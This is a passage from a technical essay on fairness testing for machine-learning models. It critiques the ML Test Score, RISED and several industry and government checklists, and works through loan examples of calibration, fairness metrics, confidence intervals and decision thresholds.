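If the slices are groups of people, this is a fairness check. If borrowers under 25 have an average score of 0.80 but 86% of them repay, the model underestimates how likely they are to repay, and the bank probably refuses some who deserve a loan.

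The text describes two versions of the check without distinguishing them. One compares the average prediction with the average outcome. The other compares predictions with outcomes at each score, so that 90% of the cases with a score of 0.9 should turn out positive. A model can pass the first check and fail the second, which is stricter. For instance, a bank lends to 200 people under 25, of whom 100 score 0.95 and 100 score 0.75. If 88 of the first group and 82 of the second repay, the average score and the repayment rate are both 85%, but the scores are too high for the first group and too low for the second. If the bank raised its decision threshold to 0.8, it would refuse the second group, even though 82% of them repay.

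Monitor 7 is more specific than Model 7 about how to respond to a problem. Breck and colleagues write that a team must set limits on acceptable quality and that a responder should be alerted immediately when the model drifts outside them.

### Two claims that the rubric omits fairness

Two recent papers describe the ML Test Score as lacking tests of fairness. In *RISED*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) propose tests to run on medical decision systems before deployment. They write that the ML Test Score lacks statistical tests of fairness, checks of calibration within subgroups, any measure of need-based equity, and an analysis of threshold sensitivity. In a table comparing evaluation tools, they mark equal performance across subgroups as outside the ML Test Score's scope.

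Bellibatlu and colleagues are right that Model 7 doesn't require a statistical fairness test, which would estimate a stated difference between groups, with its uncertainty, and compare it with a tolerance. Model 7 suggests comparing groups but doesn't state which difference to estimate, and it includes neither uncertainty nor a tolerance. "Not in scope" is still too harsh. Their table has a separate symbol for partial or qualitative coverage, which they give to TRIPOD+AI, a standard for what studies of medical prediction models must report. A rubric that tells engineers to compare predictions between groups deserves at least the same mark.

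The paper's claim about subgroup calibration is wrong as stated, since Breck and colleagues ask for calibration on slices in Monitor 7 and give an example. They don't say that the slices should be groups of people, and Monitor 7 applies after launch, whereas RISED is for use before launch. Those differences could support a narrower claim.

The rubric does not include threshold-sensitivity analysis, which measures how many decisions change when the decision threshold moves. The word "threshold" appears often in the 2017 paper, but it always means a limit for passing a test or raising an alert. The rubric comes closest to the decision threshold in one suggested remedy, adjusting a finished model, for which it cites a method by Hardt and others that uses a different decision threshold for each group.

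Need-based equity means that predictions follow what people need. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe a study by Obermeyer and others of a widely used medical risk score that steered Black patients away from programmes offering extra care. The score predicted healthcare spending, which is lower for people who have trouble getting care, whatever their health. It was calibrated within groups, so Monitor 7 would have detected no problem if the team had used spending as the outcome. Removing race from the features wouldn't have corrected the outcome either. No test in the rubric checks whether the label is a fair measure, so the criticism is correct and probably the most serious of the four.

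In the other paper, *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) writes that the rubric asks for an inclusion test before release but that none of its seven monitoring tests covers fairness. The part about release is a reasonable reading, although the rubric's entry for the test, Model 7, doesn't specify when to run it. A team earns a full point only by running the test automatically and repeatedly, so a bank that retrains its model every night could check each new version.

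None of the monitoring tests mentions fairness, inclusion or protected groups, so Narla's "none" is accurate about their wording. But a team that chose age groups as its slices for Monitor 7 would be monitoring one kind of fairness.

Monitor 7 would be a narrow kind of fairness check. Narla describes a credit model that passes a fairness audit at launch. Six months later, the lender has retrained it or serves applicants from different regions. Overall accuracy is unchanged, but the gap in approval rates between groups has grown past the limit that would have blocked the launch. Monitor 7 might raise no alert. If applicants in one group have become less likely to repay and the model has correctly lowered their scores, it is still calibrated even though the gap in approvals has grown. People can disagree about whether that gap is unfair, but the lender would want to know about it.

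The ML Test Score does mention fairness and suggests some ways to investigate it, but it leaves each team to design the actual test.

### One point for two very different tests

Suppose two banks with similar applicants buy the same loan model. Each designs its own test for the rubric item Model 7, making the choices shown here.

| Question | What Model 7 specifies | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|---|
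| Which groups? | protected categories, none of them named | men and women | five age bands |
| Which measure? | whether predictions differ materially | difference in average score | difference in the share of good borrowers who would get a loan |
| What tolerance? | nothing | 0.05 | 5 percentage points |
| How much data? | nothing | whatever arrived that month | at least 500 good borrowers in each band |
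| Which decision threshold? | nothing | none, since average scores don't depend on it | 0.7, the one in use |
| How often? | automatically and repeatedly, for a full point | once a month | before every release |
| Who acts on a failure? | nothing | nobody, as the results go into a shared folder | an engineer, after the release gate has blocked the model |

Bank A finds an average score of 0.79 for men and 0.78 for women, and the model passes. Bank B tests the model on past borrowers who repaid. The model would have approved 70% of the 500 borrowers under 25 and 85% of the 2,000 aged 45 to 54. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 19, so the model fails by a wide margin. Both banks record a full point for Model 7, although Bank A does not know that it refuses so many young borrowers who would repay.

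Neither bank has broken a rule, and even two teams that use the same software can choose very different measures. AWS's *Post-training Data and Model Bias Metrics* describes eleven for trained models and notes that no model can satisfy all of them at once. AWS's *Pre-training Bias Metrics* gives the example of wanting equal numbers of small business loans to go to middle-aged people and to everyone else. If 200 middle-aged people and 800 others apply and each group gets 100 loans, half the middle-aged applicants succeed but only one in eight of the others, which a team that wanted equal success rates would consider very unfair.

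With little data, a group can pass or fail by chance. Suppose a model is wrong about 8% of the people in a small group, and a team tests it on 60 of them, using Model 6's requirement that error be below 5%. The group would pass about 13% of the time, and a group with a true error rate of 3% would fail about 27% of the time.

There were good reasons to leave these choices open. Breck and colleagues wrote for teams all over Google, and a measure that suits loans makes little sense for speech recognition. In 2017 they could also still describe fairness research as recent. But they could have let each team choose its own groups, measure and tolerance while requiring it to write them down before running the test. Anyone who read Bank A's score could then at least have seen the bank's choices.

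### Technology Readiness Levels

NASA grades the maturity of a new technology with technology readiness levels. Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues adapted these levels to machine learning in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (2021). Their ten levels run from Level 0, basic theory, to Level 9, deployment. A system is only as mature as its least mature part, and it has to pass a review to advance.

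At Level 4, when a team first tries the technology on real data for a particular use, Lavin and colleagues want every organisation to discuss whether the model could have discriminatory effects. Reviewers return to ethics at Levels 6 and 7. At Level 7 there are tests to examine, and problems are easier to address than just before launch. Lavin and colleagues recommend a scorecard like the ML Test Score for this review. Any change to a deployed system sends it back to Level 7 or earlier, partly because a new feature can introduce bias.

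Every review also includes an ethics checklist. This is stricter than the ML Test Score, under which a team can skip Model 7 and still reach the top band. It is closer to Booking.com's rule requiring a fairness check at every maturity level. But each organisation writes its own checklist, and Lavin and colleagues specify no groups, fairness measure or tolerance. They also warn that the framework does not solve the problem of biased data.

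The ethics entry in their sample report card, for a system that examines images of brain tissue, records only that the datasets are anonymous and that the pipeline runs without metadata. Both are sensible privacy protections, but neither shows whether the system works equally well for men and women or for older and younger patients.

Level 7 also calls for tests on critical slices. Teams find these slices by multiplying the probability that a requirement fails by the requirement's value on a scale from 1 to 10. They can rank a group's risk this way only if somebody has already written a requirement about that group.

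### Checklists from cloud companies and a government

Microsoft's *ML model production checklist* has eleven questions for teams about to put a model into production. The last is "Have any ethical concerns been taken into account?", and the only guidance is that every project goes through the company's Responsible AI process. Fairness is covered separately in *AI Fairness Checklist*, where Madaio, Stark and colleagues ask teams to scrutinise a system's objectives and performance metrics, among other things.

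The production checklist includes an example of unequal quality, a classifier that is 80% accurate overall but only 55% accurate for people aged 20 to 30. Microsoft presents this as a threat to accuracy in production if many users are in that age group. If they make up 10% of the test data but 40% of real users, overall accuracy falls to about 72%. If they also make up 10% of users, accuracy stays at 80%, but the model is still wrong about nearly half of them.

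AWS's *Responsible AI Lens* (2025) is more specific and treats fairness as one of ten dimensions of responsible AI. In its advice on release criteria, AWS tells teams to measure differences between groups. It suggests demographic parity (equal shares of positive decisions), equal opportunity (equal true positive rates) and equalized odds (equal true and false positive rates), and warns that these aims can conflict. It rates skipping this step as a high risk to the team's project or business.

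AWS calls every item in its guide a consideration, not a recommendation or requirement. It leaves teams to find the best metrics for their own case and tells them not to use the guide as a compliance or assurance checklist. AWS's *RAIRC04-BP02 Consider trade-offs between release criteria* advises teams to reconsider their limits when two goals conflict and to document the decision. A bank whose model failed a fairness tolerance could therefore loosen the tolerance to meet another goal and still be following the advice, provided it kept a record, which would let an auditor see what it had done.

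The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) is stricter. Government agencies must satisfy every criterion marked as required, so strong infrastructure can't make up for a missing fairness test. Criterion 86 requires them to evaluate a model for bias and to implement and test ways of reducing it. Criterion 118 requires a readiness check at deployment, and Criterion 128 requires periodic tests afterwards.

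The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 6*, the part of the standard about bias, covers some of what Model 7 leaves open. It lists characteristics protected by Australian law, including age, disability, race and sex. It advises agencies to choose fairness measures when they design a system, break down performance by group, and continue to monitor measures of bias during rollout and operation. It accepts some differences between groups, since measures that favour disadvantaged groups can be worth keeping.

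For monitoring, the standard also suggests checking whether some demographic groups are not using the system at all. No test in the ML Test Score would find this. If an online loan form doesn't work with screen readers, blind people who rely on that software never apply, so a comparison of scores or error rates among applicants can't include them.

Much of this is still only advice. The Digital Transformation Agency states that its explanatory notes are not mandatory unless they say so. The notes contain both the recommendation to choose fairness measures and the statement that performance testing under Criterion 96 includes fairness. Deciding who receives an alert is only a recommended criterion, and so is regression testing, which may show whether a new version has become less fair. The standard sets no numerical tolerance for differences between groups, so an agency could probably satisfy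 Criterion 86 with a test as weak as Bank A's.

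## How to test whether a model treats groups differently

To turn the rubric's inclusion test into a statistical fairness test, a team has to choose the groups and a measure, estimate the measure from data, work out how uncertain the estimate is, set a tolerance, and decide which results count as a pass or a fail. It should write down its choices before seeing any results. Otherwise it can pick the measure that makes its model look fairest, or widen the tolerance until the model passes.

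An ordinary software test compares one output with one correct answer. *Fairness Testing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 100 papers, explains that fairness tests are harder to design because the outputs for different groups have to be examined together, and the correct answer depends on which definition of fairness is used.

### Groups and data

The law often determines which characteristics matter, but a team still has to divide people into groups. A single age band for everyone under 40 could hide a problem that affects only borrowers under 25. Narrower bands would reveal it, but each contains fewer people, so the estimates are less precise. The team also needs a minimum group size and a plan for groups that fall below it.

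A model can be tested without comparing groups. Chen and colleagues describe changing a person's sex or age in the input, leaving everything else the same, and checking whether the output changes. This finds models that use the characteristic directly. But a loan model with no age feature always passes this test for age, even if, as in the earlier example, it refuses far more young applicants because of their short credit histories. Finding that difference requires a comparison between groups.

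The bank knows the outcomes only of people it lent to, so it has to test its model on past borrowers. A good result is therefore weak evidence about the kinds of applicants the bank used to turn down. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Whence Is A Model Fair?*, warn that if a team draws its test set at random from the same records as its training data, both sets will contain any bias in those records.

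Their remedy is to match members of different groups who are alike in other respects. In census data on income, they could match only 19% of the test set this way, and among the matched people the model predicted a high income equally often for men and women. This is a narrower test, though, because if discrimination keeps women out of well-paid occupations, comparing men and women in the same occupation removes that effect.

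### What each measure shows

Suppose the bank tests its model on 1,100 past borrowers in two groups. All the numbers are invented.

| | Group A | Group B | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 1,000 | 100 | |
| Repaid (base rate) | 900 (90%) | 60 (60%) | |
| Repaid, and the model would approve them | 720 | 42 | |
| Defaulted, and the model would approve them | 30 | 8 | |
| Selection rate (share approved) | 75% | 50% | difference 0.25, ratio 0.67 |
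| True positive rate | 80% | 70% | difference 0.10 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 20% | difference 0.10 |
| Share of those approved who repaid | 96% | 84% | difference 0.12 |

The demographic parity difference is the gap between the groups' selection rates, here 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. The selection-rate ratio is 0.50 / 0.75 = 0.67. Neither measure depends on who repaid. Even a model that predicted every outcome perfectly would have a ratio of 0.67, because it would approve 90% of group A and 60% of group B. A team could see that as a reason to reject these measures or to ask why a smaller share of group B repays.

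Equalized odds compares both true and false positive rates, while equal opportunity compares only true positive rates. In the table, both rates differ by 0.10 between the groups, and the model is more lenient with group A on both. A team that wants one number can take the larger gap. Peng and colleagues instead average the signed gaps, which is risky because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. If group B had a true positive rate 0.10 lower than group A's and a false positive rate 0.10 higher, the average would be zero.

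To check calibration within a group, a team can sort the group's members into bins by score and find the absolute difference in each bin between the average score and the share who repaid. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of people in each bin. For the 200 borrowers under 25 in the earlier example, the scores were 0.07 too high in one half and 0.07 too low in the other, so the ECE is 0.07, even though the group's average score equaled its repayment rate.

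In small groups the ECE tends to be too high, because chance differences in either direction increase it. If 40 people each have a true repayment probability of 0.8 and a score of 0.8, the share who repay will still differ from 0.8 by about 0.05 on average.

The AUC gap is the difference between the highest and the lowest AUC of any group. A group's AUC measures ranking: it is the chance that a random member who repaid outscores a random one who defaulted. If the bank subtracted 0.3 from every score in group B, it would refuse many more of the group's members, but their order, and therefore the group's AUC, would stay the same. In census data on income, Bellibatlu and colleagues found an AUC gap of only 0.053 even though the selection-rate ratio was 0.43.

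Selection rates and error rates depend on the decision threshold, so the bank has to compare them at the threshold it uses. Calibration and AUC don't depend on the threshold.

### The four-fifths rule and its legal limits

Narla describes the four-fifths rule from US employment law, under which a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact. The rule is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. A low ratio is not automatically illegal, but according to the National Law Review (2026), the guidelines require an employer whose procedure has an adverse impact to show that the procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity. They define a selection procedure broadly enough to include AI screening tools.

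The guidelines lost much of their official support in 2026. In June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination. The government's personnel office removed its references to them on July 31, a change that NT Lakis expects to have limited effect on private employers (*OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*, 2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission plans to rescind its own interpretive part. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, final action is projected for November 2026 and would take effect in January 2027.

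Unequal selection rates would still carry legal risk if the guidelines were rescinded. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) notes that employers would still be liable for disparate impact, which is disproportionate harm to a protected group from a policy that looks neutral. That liability is in question because a case about it is headed to the Supreme Court, according to Law360's *Employment Authority*.

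The bank can't treat 0.8 as a legal limit. For a lender, the four-fifths rule is a convention borrowed from another field, and Narla notes that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers lending, does not adopt it. A federal rule in force since July 21, 2026 states that the Act creates no liability for disparate impact at all, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Critics at the consumer-law group NCLC say this breaks with 50 years of consistent authority, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) considers it unclear whether courts will agree with the rule.

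The ratio also has a mathematical weakness because it depends on whether a team counts approvals or refusals. In Narla's study of Lending Club loans, one model predicted default 2.8 times as often for borrowers in the lowest income quarter as for those in the highest, but for under 4% of borrowers in every income quarter. If the lender refused exactly the borrowers predicted to default, the ratio of refusals would be 2.8, far outside the limit. The lender would still approve more than 96% of each group, so the ratio of approvals would be at least 0.96, comfortably within the limit.

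Narla then adjusted the decision thresholds to equalize the rates. The ratio of predicted default rates fell from 2.8 to 0.97, close to parity, but the adjusted model achieved this by predicting default for about 40% of borrowers in every quarter, from poorest to richest. Only 20% of loans in the data had defaulted. A team should therefore report the rates along with any ratio.

### Why a model can't satisfy every measure

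If base rates differ, some of these measures conflict. Narla cites a 2017 proof by Alexandra Chouldechova, which rests on a short calculation. Let *p* be a group's base rate, TPR and FPR its true and false positive rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) the share of its approved members who repay. Of all the group's members, a share *p* × TPR are approved and repay, and a share (1 − *p*) × FPR are approved and default. Among those approved, the ratio of defaulters to repayers is therefore

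(1 − PPV) / PPV = (1 − *p*) × FPR / (*p* × TPR),

which rearranges to

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR.

If two groups have the same PPV and true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. For example, suppose two groups of 1,000 people each have a PPV of 0.8 and a true positive rate of 0.6.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 500 | 200 |
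| Approved and would repay | 300 | 120 |
| Approved and would default | 75 | 30 |
| Share of those approved who repay | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 75 / 500 = 0.15 | 30 / 800 = 0.0375 |

Approved applicants repay at the same rate in both groups, and the bank approves the same share of applicants who would repay in each. But an applicant who would default is four times as likely to get a loan in the first group as in the second. The bank could equalize these false positive rates only by letting one of the other two rates differ between the groups. All three can be equal if the groups have the same base rate of repayment or if the model approves nobody who would default, but neither is likely with real loans.

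A readiness rubric therefore can't require a model to be fair on every measure, so a team has to choose measures based on who gets hurt by which mistake. A lender harms applicants mainly by refusing people who would repay, so the true positive rate is a sensible primary measure for loans. A hospital that uses risk scores to advise patients has more reason to care about calibration, since patients and doctors will act on the probability itself.

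### From an estimate to a verdict

Suppose the bank chooses the true positive rate and sets a tolerance of 0.05. Its model would approve 720 of the 900 good borrowers in group A and 42 of the 60 in group B, so the estimated gap is 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10. The standard error of the gap, which measures how much it would vary from sample to sample, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 900 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 60) ≈ 0.061.

The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about −0.02 to 0.22. The same data support three different conclusions.

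| Rule | What the bank checks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| point estimate | whether 0.10 is above 0.05 | fail |
| significance test | whether the interval includes zero | no difference found |
| interval | whether the whole interval is on one side of 0.05 | inconclusive |

The point estimate does not account for chance. If the model approved three more of the 60 good borrowers in group B, the estimated gap would be 0.05 and the model would pass.

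The significance test is worse, because a team is more likely to pass it with less data. A bank that tested only 20 people in group B would almost never find a significant difference. With a million good borrowers in each group, it would find one between true positive rates of 80.0% and 79.8%, a gap that hardly anyone would consider unfair.

The interval rule is the best of the three because it distinguishes evidence that the gap is small from a lack of evidence. But group B has so few people that the bank can't pass. Even if the model approved exactly 80% of good borrowers in both groups, the interval would run from about −0.10 to 0.10.

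More data on group A would hardly help, since group B accounts for 95% of the variance. If the two rates stayed the same, the bank would need about 440 good borrowers in group B to raise the lower end of the interval to 0.05. At a base rate of 60%, that means over 700 borrowers in group B rather than 100. If the true gap is 0.10, a sample of that size gives the bank only an even chance of detecting that the gap exceeds the tolerance. For an 80% chance, it would need about 1,500 good borrowers in group B.

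A bank may need years to collect that much data, so it has to decide in advance how to treat an inconclusive result. Counting it as a pass gives the smallest groups the least protection, but if it counts as a fail, the bank may never be able to release a model. The bank could combine several years of loans or release the model to a limited number of applicants while it collects outcomes, either of which is better than recording a pass.

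The tolerance should depend on the size of the harm. If 10,000 good borrowers from group B apply each year, a gap of 0.05 means the model refuses 500 more of them than it would at group A's rate. Someone has to decide whether that is acceptable, since no statistical method can determine it.

### The largest of many gaps

With more than two groups, teams commonly report the difference between the best and worst groups' results. This exaggerates inequality, because chance tends to make the best result better, and the worst result worse, than those groups' true performance.

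Suppose a model has a true positive rate of exactly 80% in each of five age bands, and the bank tests it on about 180 good borrowers per band. Each estimated rate then has a standard error of 0.03, and the expected gap between the highest and lowest is about 0.07, although the true gap is zero. If the bank fails any model whose estimated gap exceeds 0.05, this one would fail about three times in four. The expected gap would be 0.034 with two bands and 0.092 with ten, so testing more groups makes a model look less fair.

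Small groups make the problem much worse. Narla's test set of 1,235 criminal defendants included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. One model had an equalized odds difference of 1.000, the largest possible. Excluding groups of fewer than 30 people, which removed only these eight defendants, lowered the difference to 0.296.

Including these eight people could even reverse a conclusion. When Narla applied a fairness constraint to another model, the demographic parity difference rose from 0.545 to 0.714, so the constraint seemed to make the model less fair. Among only the larger groups, the difference fell from 0.385 to 0.187.

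Excluding small groups makes the figures more stable, but leaves nobody knowing whether the model works for those people. A team should list these groups as untested. To estimate how large a gap could arise by chance, it can also shuffle the group labels of the good borrowers many times and record the largest gap after each shuffle. If 40% of shuffles produce a gap as large as the real one, the real gap is weak evidence of unequal treatment.

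A similar problem arises when a team tests many groups or measures separately. If eight independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 34%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Holm's method is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme if there were no real difference.)

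For example, a team compares four groups with a reference group and gets p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20. Without a correction, the first three differences are significant at the 0.05 level. With Bonferroni, only the first is significant, because the threshold drops to 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125. With Holm's method, the second is also significant, because 0.015 is below 0.05 / 3 = 0.0167, but the third is not, because 0.03 is above 0.05 / 2 = 0.025.

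Corrections that reduce false alarms also make a test miss more real differences. In a fairness test, fewer false alarms benefit the team that built the model, while missed differences harm the people it scores. A pass under the interval rule also needs no correction when every group has to pass. The rule approves a model that is unfair to one group only if the test for that group is wrong, and testing other groups doesn't make that more likely. Testing the same model repeatedly over time raises further problems.

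### RISED's design

Bellibatlu and colleagues designed RISED, their framework for medical decision systems, to carry out all these steps in one program. Its name stands for five dimensions. Reliability concerns whether decisions stay the same when a hospital records the same facts slightly differently. Inclusivity covers differences between groups, Sensitivity covers the decision threshold, Equity compares scores with patients' needs, and Deployability covers speed and the consistency of explanations. A model must meet all eight blocking criteria, which come from four of the dimensions.

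RISED's Equity check can't block a model, because its result depends too much on how a team measures need. In records from 130 US hospitals, a readmission model's scores correlated at 0.15 with actual readmission and at 0.76 with the number of earlier hospital stays. The second figure is high partly because earlier stays were one of the model's features. Under RISED, such a disagreement is therefore a sign that the team needs an independent measure of need, such as a nurse's assessment.

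For Inclusivity, the AUC gap between groups must be at most 0.05 for each characteristic, such as race or age, and the ECE must be at most 0.10 in every group. Results for groups of fewer than 30 patients appear in the report but are not supposed to affect the verdict. The program calculates a 95% interval for the AUC gap by bootstrapping. It draws 1,000 samples from the test set, picking patients at random and allowing repeats, and measures how much the gap varies. It also adjusts the interval for bias and skew. The model passes if the whole interval is below 0.05 and fails if the whole interval is above 0.05. Otherwise, the verdict is inconclusive.

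The program also applies Holm's correction across the eight criteria, but the published p-values are hard to interpret. For Reliability, the stated null hypothesis is that at least 5% of decisions change. The reported p-value, below 0.001, would be strong evidence that fewer than 5% change, yet the measured rate is 6.4% and the verdict is a fail. The intervals are a better guide to the results than the correction.

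The choice of rule matters in RISED's own results. Bellibatlu and colleagues compared three kinds of model on a set of artificial patients. One with an AUC gap of 0.056 failed based on the point estimate, while one with a larger gap of 0.059 was judged inconclusive based on the interval.

### RISED's results for groups

Bellibatlu and colleagues applied RISED to seven health datasets, one artificial and six real. For each dataset, they trained the same type of model on 80% of it and tested the model on the rest.

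| Dataset and predicted outcome | People or stays in the test set | Overall AUC | AUC gap (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial patients, adverse event | 2,000 | 0.961 | 0.059 (0.042 to 0.066) | inconclusive |
| UCI Heart Disease, 1989 | 61 | 0.867 | 0.118 (none) | inconclusive |
| Diabetes 130, readmission, 1999–2008 | 19,899 | 0.636 | 0.262 (0.110 to 0.346) | fail |
| NHIS 2023 survey, diabetes | 5,423 | 0.839 | 0.183 (0.113 to 0.240) | fail |
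| NHIS 2024 survey, heart disease | 1,950 | 0.836 | 0.328 (0.248 to 0.718) | fail |
| NHANES 2021–2023 survey, diabetes | 820 | 0.964 | 0.075 (0.037 to 0.141) | inconclusive |
| BRFSS 2024 telephone survey, heart disease | 8,978 | 0.767 | 0.233 (0.164 to 0.272) | fail |

Four of the seven models fail and none passes. Overall AUC is a poor guide to the gap between groups. The two NHIS models have almost the same AUC, but their estimated gaps are 0.183 and 0.328. These results support testing groups separately, though several of the figures are less reliable than they look.

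The largest gap, 0.328 on NHIS 2024, depends heavily on two tiny groups: about 14 American Indian and Alaska Native people, and about 26 people in a category for other races. Only 7.5% of people in the dataset had heart disease, so the first group probably contained about one person with it. The group's AUC would then be the share of the other 13 whom the model ranked below that person, and moving that person one place in the ranking would change it by 0.08. The top of the interval, 0.718, would require a group with an AUC below 0.29, which is far worse than guessing.

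RISED's rule excludes these two groups, but the headline figure includes them. Without them, the gap is 0.221, a third smaller. Bellibatlu and colleagues report that the lower end of the interval is still well above 0.05, so the verdict doesn't change.

A minimum of 30 patients is also inadequate because the precision of an AUC depends on how many people have the outcome and how many don't. In the artificial dataset, only 6 of the 1,835 people aged 18 to 44 had the adverse event. A random fifth of this group has about 367 people, far above the minimum, but probably includes only one or two events. Requiring, say, 30 people with the outcome and 30 without it would have caught this problem.

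RISED is also inconsistent, because it defines the gap within one characteristic but reports it across several. For the artificial patients, the gap of 0.059 is the difference between people aged 75 or over, with an AUC of 0.923, and people in the "other" race category, with 0.982. These groups can overlap, since an 80-year-old can belong to both. The gap between races alone was 0.031, which is within the tolerance. Comparing across characteristics also means comparing more groups, 15 in this dataset, which increases the gap expected by chance.

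Comparisons that involve age are especially hard to interpret. Age was among the strongest predictors for the artificial patients. In a group of all ages, the model could rank a 90-year-old above a 30-year-old largely on age, but it lost most of that advantage among people over 75. Even the best possible model would probably have a lower AUC within an age band than within a racial group that includes all ages. Bellibatlu and colleagues attribute the failure on BRFSS to age differences, so part of that gap may also come from the narrower range of ages within each group.

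The results also don't fully support the paper's conclusion that the severity of the verdicts depends on the quality of the features and not on the size of the dataset. NHANES got a milder verdict than the other surveys, and its model had an excellent feature, a blood test used to diagnose diabetes. But its test set had only 820 people, and its estimated gap of 0.075 is above the tolerance. With ten times as many people and the same estimate, the interval would have been about a third as wide, and the model would probably have failed.

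The bootstrap intervals for the hospital data, by contrast, are too narrow. The Diabetes 130 dataset lists hospital stays, and some patients have several. The bootstrap treated each stay as independent, which overstates how much information the data contain, as Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge. Resampling patients instead of stays would widen the intervals.

RISED's sample-size advice is too optimistic as well. Bellibatlu and colleagues estimate that about 3,000 people per group are enough to detect an AUC gap 0.01 above the tolerance. They appear to assume the AUC has a variance of 0.005 in a group of 400. On that assumption, with 3,000 people in each of two groups, the gap would have a standard error of about 0.037, much too large to detect a difference of 0.01.

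The tolerance of 0.05 is a convention. Bellibatlu and colleagues say it reflects the spirit of what US medical regulators expect and is consistent with the defaults in fairness software. They advise users to adjust it, and they have not tested whether models that meet it do less harm. If the tolerance were doubled to 0.10, the same four models would still fail, because the lower end of the interval is above 0.10 for each of them, and only the model for the artificial patients would pass.

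## How to test the decision threshold

Even a perfectly calibrated model leads to bad decisions if the decision threshold is in the wrong place. A team therefore has to check whether the threshold fits the costs of the two kinds of mistake, and how much would change for each group if it moved. (In research on police searches, "threshold test" means something else: a statistical method for inferring whether officers search some racial groups on weaker evidence than others.)

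### Choosing the threshold from costs

Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive, such as a loan to someone who defaults, and C_FN the cost of a false negative, such as refusing someone who would repay. If an applicant repays with probability *p*, lending has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP and refusing has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. Lending is cheaper when

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

With the earlier figures of $700 for a default and $300 for a lost profit, this gives 700 / 1,000 = 0.7, the same break-even point as before. In medicine, a false negative is usually the worse mistake. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives an example in which missing a cancer does four times as much harm as an unnecessary procedure. Doctors should then operate when the risk of cancer exceeds 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2.

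Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the classic derivation of the threshold formula. He points out that standard learning algorithms aim for accuracy and so implicitly use a threshold of 0.5, which is right only if both kinds of mistake are equally serious. Openja, Khomh and colleagues (2024), in *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild*, list three reasons why 0.5 may be unsuitable: the scores are not calibrated, one outcome is much rarer than the other, or the team trains the model on one metric and evaluates it on another. Rarity alone is not a good reason, because the base rate doesn't appear in the formula. If the scores are calibrated and the mistakes are equally serious, 0.5 is right even for a rare outcome, although few cases will reach it.

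*Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, from the documentation of the widely used free library scikit-learn, shows how much a default threshold can cost. It uses 1,000 German loans, of which 300 are bad, and assumes that accepting a bad loan costs five times as much as refusing a good one. The model predicts bad loans, so the bank refuses applicants who score above the threshold. At the default threshold of 0.5, mistakes on the test data cost 232 units. A search on the training data for the threshold with the lowest cost chose 0.02, which reduced the cost on the test data to 134. Refusing everyone would have cost 175 units, one for each good loan in the test data, which is less than the cost of using the model at its default threshold.

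The formula gives a threshold of 1 / (1 + 5), or about 0.17 (the documentation says 1/5), and the best threshold should have been near that if the model's scores were calibrated. The search found 0.02, which suggests that they weren't, though with so few loans chance may also have played a part. When scikit-learn tuned the threshold on the loans used to train the model, the result was 0.28. A team should therefore choose the threshold on data the model hasn't seen, and check calibration near it.

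Someone also has to decide whose costs to count. The $300 is the bank's lost profit and excludes any harm to the refused applicant. If a wrongful refusal also does $300 of harm to the applicant, the threshold falls to 700 / 1,300, or 0.54. A default harms the borrower too, and counting that harm would raise the threshold again. A rubric can't settle whose costs to count, but it could require the team to write down which costs it used.

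### Why AUC can't reveal a bad choice

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, and moving the threshold changes no score. In the German example, the model has the same ROC curve at both thresholds, although its mistakes cost 73% more at one than at the other. (The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold.)

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) explains that, for a calibrated model, AUC amounts to an average cost over many thresholds, weighted by how often the model gives each score. The relative importance of false positives and false negatives then depends on the spread of the model's scores, when it should depend on somebody's judgement about harm. Accuracy uses one threshold but counts both mistakes equally. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610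 papers from three conferences in 2024. More than half of the papers on yes-or-no predictions at two of the conferences reported accuracy, while AUC was more common at the third, a health conference.

AUC also doesn't show how often a positive decision is correct. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which is about predicting violence, gives approximate figures for a model with an AUC of 0.70. If the base rate is 50%, 70% of the people the model flags go on to have the outcome. That falls to 25% at a base rate of 10%, and to 10% at a base rate of 3%.

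### The same model at two thresholds

Suppose a loan model gives only three scores, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and is perfectly calibrated in two groups of 1,000 applicants.

| Score | Group A | Of these, would repay | Group B | Of these, would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 400 | 80 | 600 | 120 |
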